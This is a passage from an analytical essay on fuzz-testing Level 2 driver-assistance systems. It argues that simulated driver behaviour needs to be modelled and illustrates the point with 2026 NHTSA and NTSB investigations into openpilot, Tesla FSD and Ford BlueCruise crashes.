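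There is less guidance for systems that steer and control speed together (Level 2). In the synopsis of *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board blames a lack of federal guidance on these systems for "safety-critical design gaps". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises lawmakers, likewise finds no consensus on how to evaluate automated vehicle technologies. A US maker can therefore decide whether to fuzz a Level 2 system before selling it, and how thoroughly.

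### What practitioners say they need

Testers report the same gap. Liao and colleagues drew seven demands from their survey. The first three concern most of what a safety case needs from fuzzing: more varied rare situations, a smaller difference between simulation and the road, and more comprehensive test criteria. The other four are defences against attacks, cooperation between vehicles that communicate, better test cases from language models, and more reliable combination of text and images when testers use large models.

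The demand for better criteria may be the hardest to meet by building another fuzzer. Researchers can show that a new tool finds more failures than an old one, but engineers also have to decide when to stop testing, and they can't tell that from a count of failures. Practitioners in the survey cared most about dependability, robustness and deployment, while academics leaned towards new techniques.

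The survey is weak evidence of what the industry as a whole wants. Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails, received 206 replies, kept the 90 they judged complete and of high quality, and added ten from a pilot. Only 27 people answered the follow-up, which asked for the reasons behind their answers. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had one to five years' experience of testing such systems. They also worked mainly on higher levels of automation, which may be why a better model of the supervising driver is not among the seven demands.

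### The missing driver

Most fuzzing campaigns leave the driver out. FusED, for instance, let openpilot drive until it crashed or the time ran out, and nobody in the simulated car ever touched the brake. This is reasonable for finding faults in the software. For a safety claim about driver assistance, it leaves out half of the system:

crashes = dangerous situations × share the system misses × share of those the driver also misses

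The last two factors aren't independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system misses one stopped car in 1,000 and the driver fails to react to 5% of those misses. The car then hits one stopped car in 20,000. If the developer uses fuzzing to halve the system's misses to one in 2,000, drivers will see it fail less often and may watch the road less. If they then fail to react to 15% of the misses, the car hits one stopped car in about 13,300, so the better software has caused more crashes. A large enough improvement would outweigh this effect, but a fuzzing campaign without a driver could not show whether crashes had risen or fallen.

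A driver model for this purpose has to do more than react after a fixed delay. The reference driver in UN Regulation 157 is always attentive, but a supervising driver may be looking at a screen, may not know that the software has stopped recognising the car ahead, or may wait to see whether the software will brake. Three US investigations active in 2026 show how much these differences matter. None shows that fuzzing would have prevented a crash, but each suggests what a fuzzing campaign would have to include to be relevant.

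### openpilot and stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, of comma.ai's devices and openpilot. The evaluation covers about 30,000 devices from the last three generations, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). It concerns five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and 11 others suffered injuries. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes and says it "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

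That suspicion is preliminary, and investigators still have to establish which hardware and software each car was running. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

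The scenario space for this kind of crash must include stationary vehicles in the lane, with and without flashing lights, approached at full motorway speed. In FusED's tests, openpilot never drove faster than 45 mph. The space must also list software versions, because even if comma.ai had tested its official release perfectly, the results wouldn't have covered a modified version whose developers had changed how the car follows or brakes.

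comma.ai already knew about the hazard, so more scenarios alone would not settle the matter. According to Infobae, the company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control and that the system has limits in hard braking. Under ISO 21448, this is a known hazardous scenario. A system that may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² needs 129 m to stop from 30 m/s (67 mph), so if it first recognises a stopped car at 100 m, it will hit the car unless the driver brakes harder. A fuzzer would report a collision, and the developer could fairly answer that the driver is supposed to step in.

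The useful test is whether real drivers would intervene. The driver model has to include people who have used the system for months without trouble, and who may have read in comma.ai's advertising, which NHTSA quotes, that it "can drive for hours without intervention". It also has to include the cues drivers get from the car. For example, a driver who sees the car slow down gently may assume that it has recognised the obstacle and will stop.

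### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opens an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road and what is on it. Since Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, the cars have had software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

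NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions such as glare or dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. In the similar crashes disclosed in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

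A fuzzer could vary the angle of the sun, the density of the dust and the distance to the car ahead. The suspected defect is a missing or late warning, so an oracle that records how early the warning came and compares that with the time drivers need would be better than one that reports only collisions. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react covers 75 m before braking and another 64 m while stopping at 7 m/s², so the warning has to come at least 139 m, or 4.6 seconds, before the obstacle.

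It would also have to count false warnings, since software that warned whenever the sun was low would pass a test that counted only missed warnings, and drivers would soon ignore it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for counts of both correct and false detections, and for any trade-offs that arose when Tesla reduced false braking. It also asks why an update in 2024 changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver model with a fixed reaction time would give the same result for both alert designs.

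A better model would probably need the kinds of information NHTSA requests in its letter. The agency writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Besides simulations and test results, it requests Tesla's data on how quickly people react when they have to take over, how Tesla recruited the people it studied, and what Tesla knows about customers' understanding of the system. Reaction times from Tesla employees who know they are being tested would make the system look safer than it is for an ordinary customer at the end of a long drive.

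### BlueCruise and the driver's eyes

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In San Antonio, the car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph at night. In Philadelphia, it hit a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impact. In both cases, a car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before.

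That last detail would belong in the scenario space. A vehicle that leaves the lane late can reveal an obstacle it was hiding, and a search that only places stationary cars on an empty road would never produce that situation. NTSB judged that responding to stationary vehicles in the dark while travelling at motorway speed was probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision warning and emergency braking at the time. Here, too, the system's limits were known or at least predictable, and the outcome depended on the driver.

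The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver had enough time to see the Honda and react, but was looking at the car's screen and relying too much on the system. He repeatedly glanced at the road, and each brief glance reset the timer for the distraction warning in Ford's driver monitoring system.

A simple model shows why such a pattern is dangerous. The driver repeatedly looks away for three seconds, then looks at the road for one. A stationary car comes into view 150 m ahead at a random moment. The driver notices it as soon as he looks at the road, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 7 m/s².

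| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time before braking must begin | Drivers who brake too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 29 m | 6.0 s | 0% |
| 65 mph | 60 m | 3.1 s | 35% |
| 74.7 mph | 80 m | 2.1 s | 60% |

At 74.7 mph, 2.1 seconds minus the reaction time leaves 0.6 seconds, so the driver is too late if he keeps looking away for more than another 0.6 seconds, which is the case during 2.4 of every 4 seconds. A monitor that warns after five seconds of continuous distraction would never warn this driver, although he spends three quarters of the time looking away. The model may also underestimate how often he is too late, since one second may be too short to recognise that a car ahead isn't moving. The 150 m and the glance times are assumptions, not data from the crash.

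A fuzzer could use a model like this to search for combinations of traffic and glances in which the system, the driver monitoring and the driver all fail. It might find, for example, that a threshold on total time looking away catches patterns that a resetting timer misses. For much the same reason, the NTSB recommends that Ford warn drivers when short distractions add up.

The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, so a scenario space that covers the crash would need to include drivers like her. Ford's monitoring could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The scenario space would also need to include the settings that drivers can choose. Ford let them switch off automatic emergency braking and set the speed assistance to allow up to 20 mph above the limit, and BlueCruise remained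 available hands-free in work zones. A campaign that tested only the factory settings would have missed configurations that some customers use.

A tester who adds simulated drivers has to validate them as carefully as the simulated cameras and radar, but the road data for doing so are poor. NTSB concludes that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete, in part because the system Ford uses to send data from its cars doesn't report airbag deployments. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A developer who predicts from simulation that drivers will catch 95% of a system's failures currently has no reliable public record to check that prediction against.
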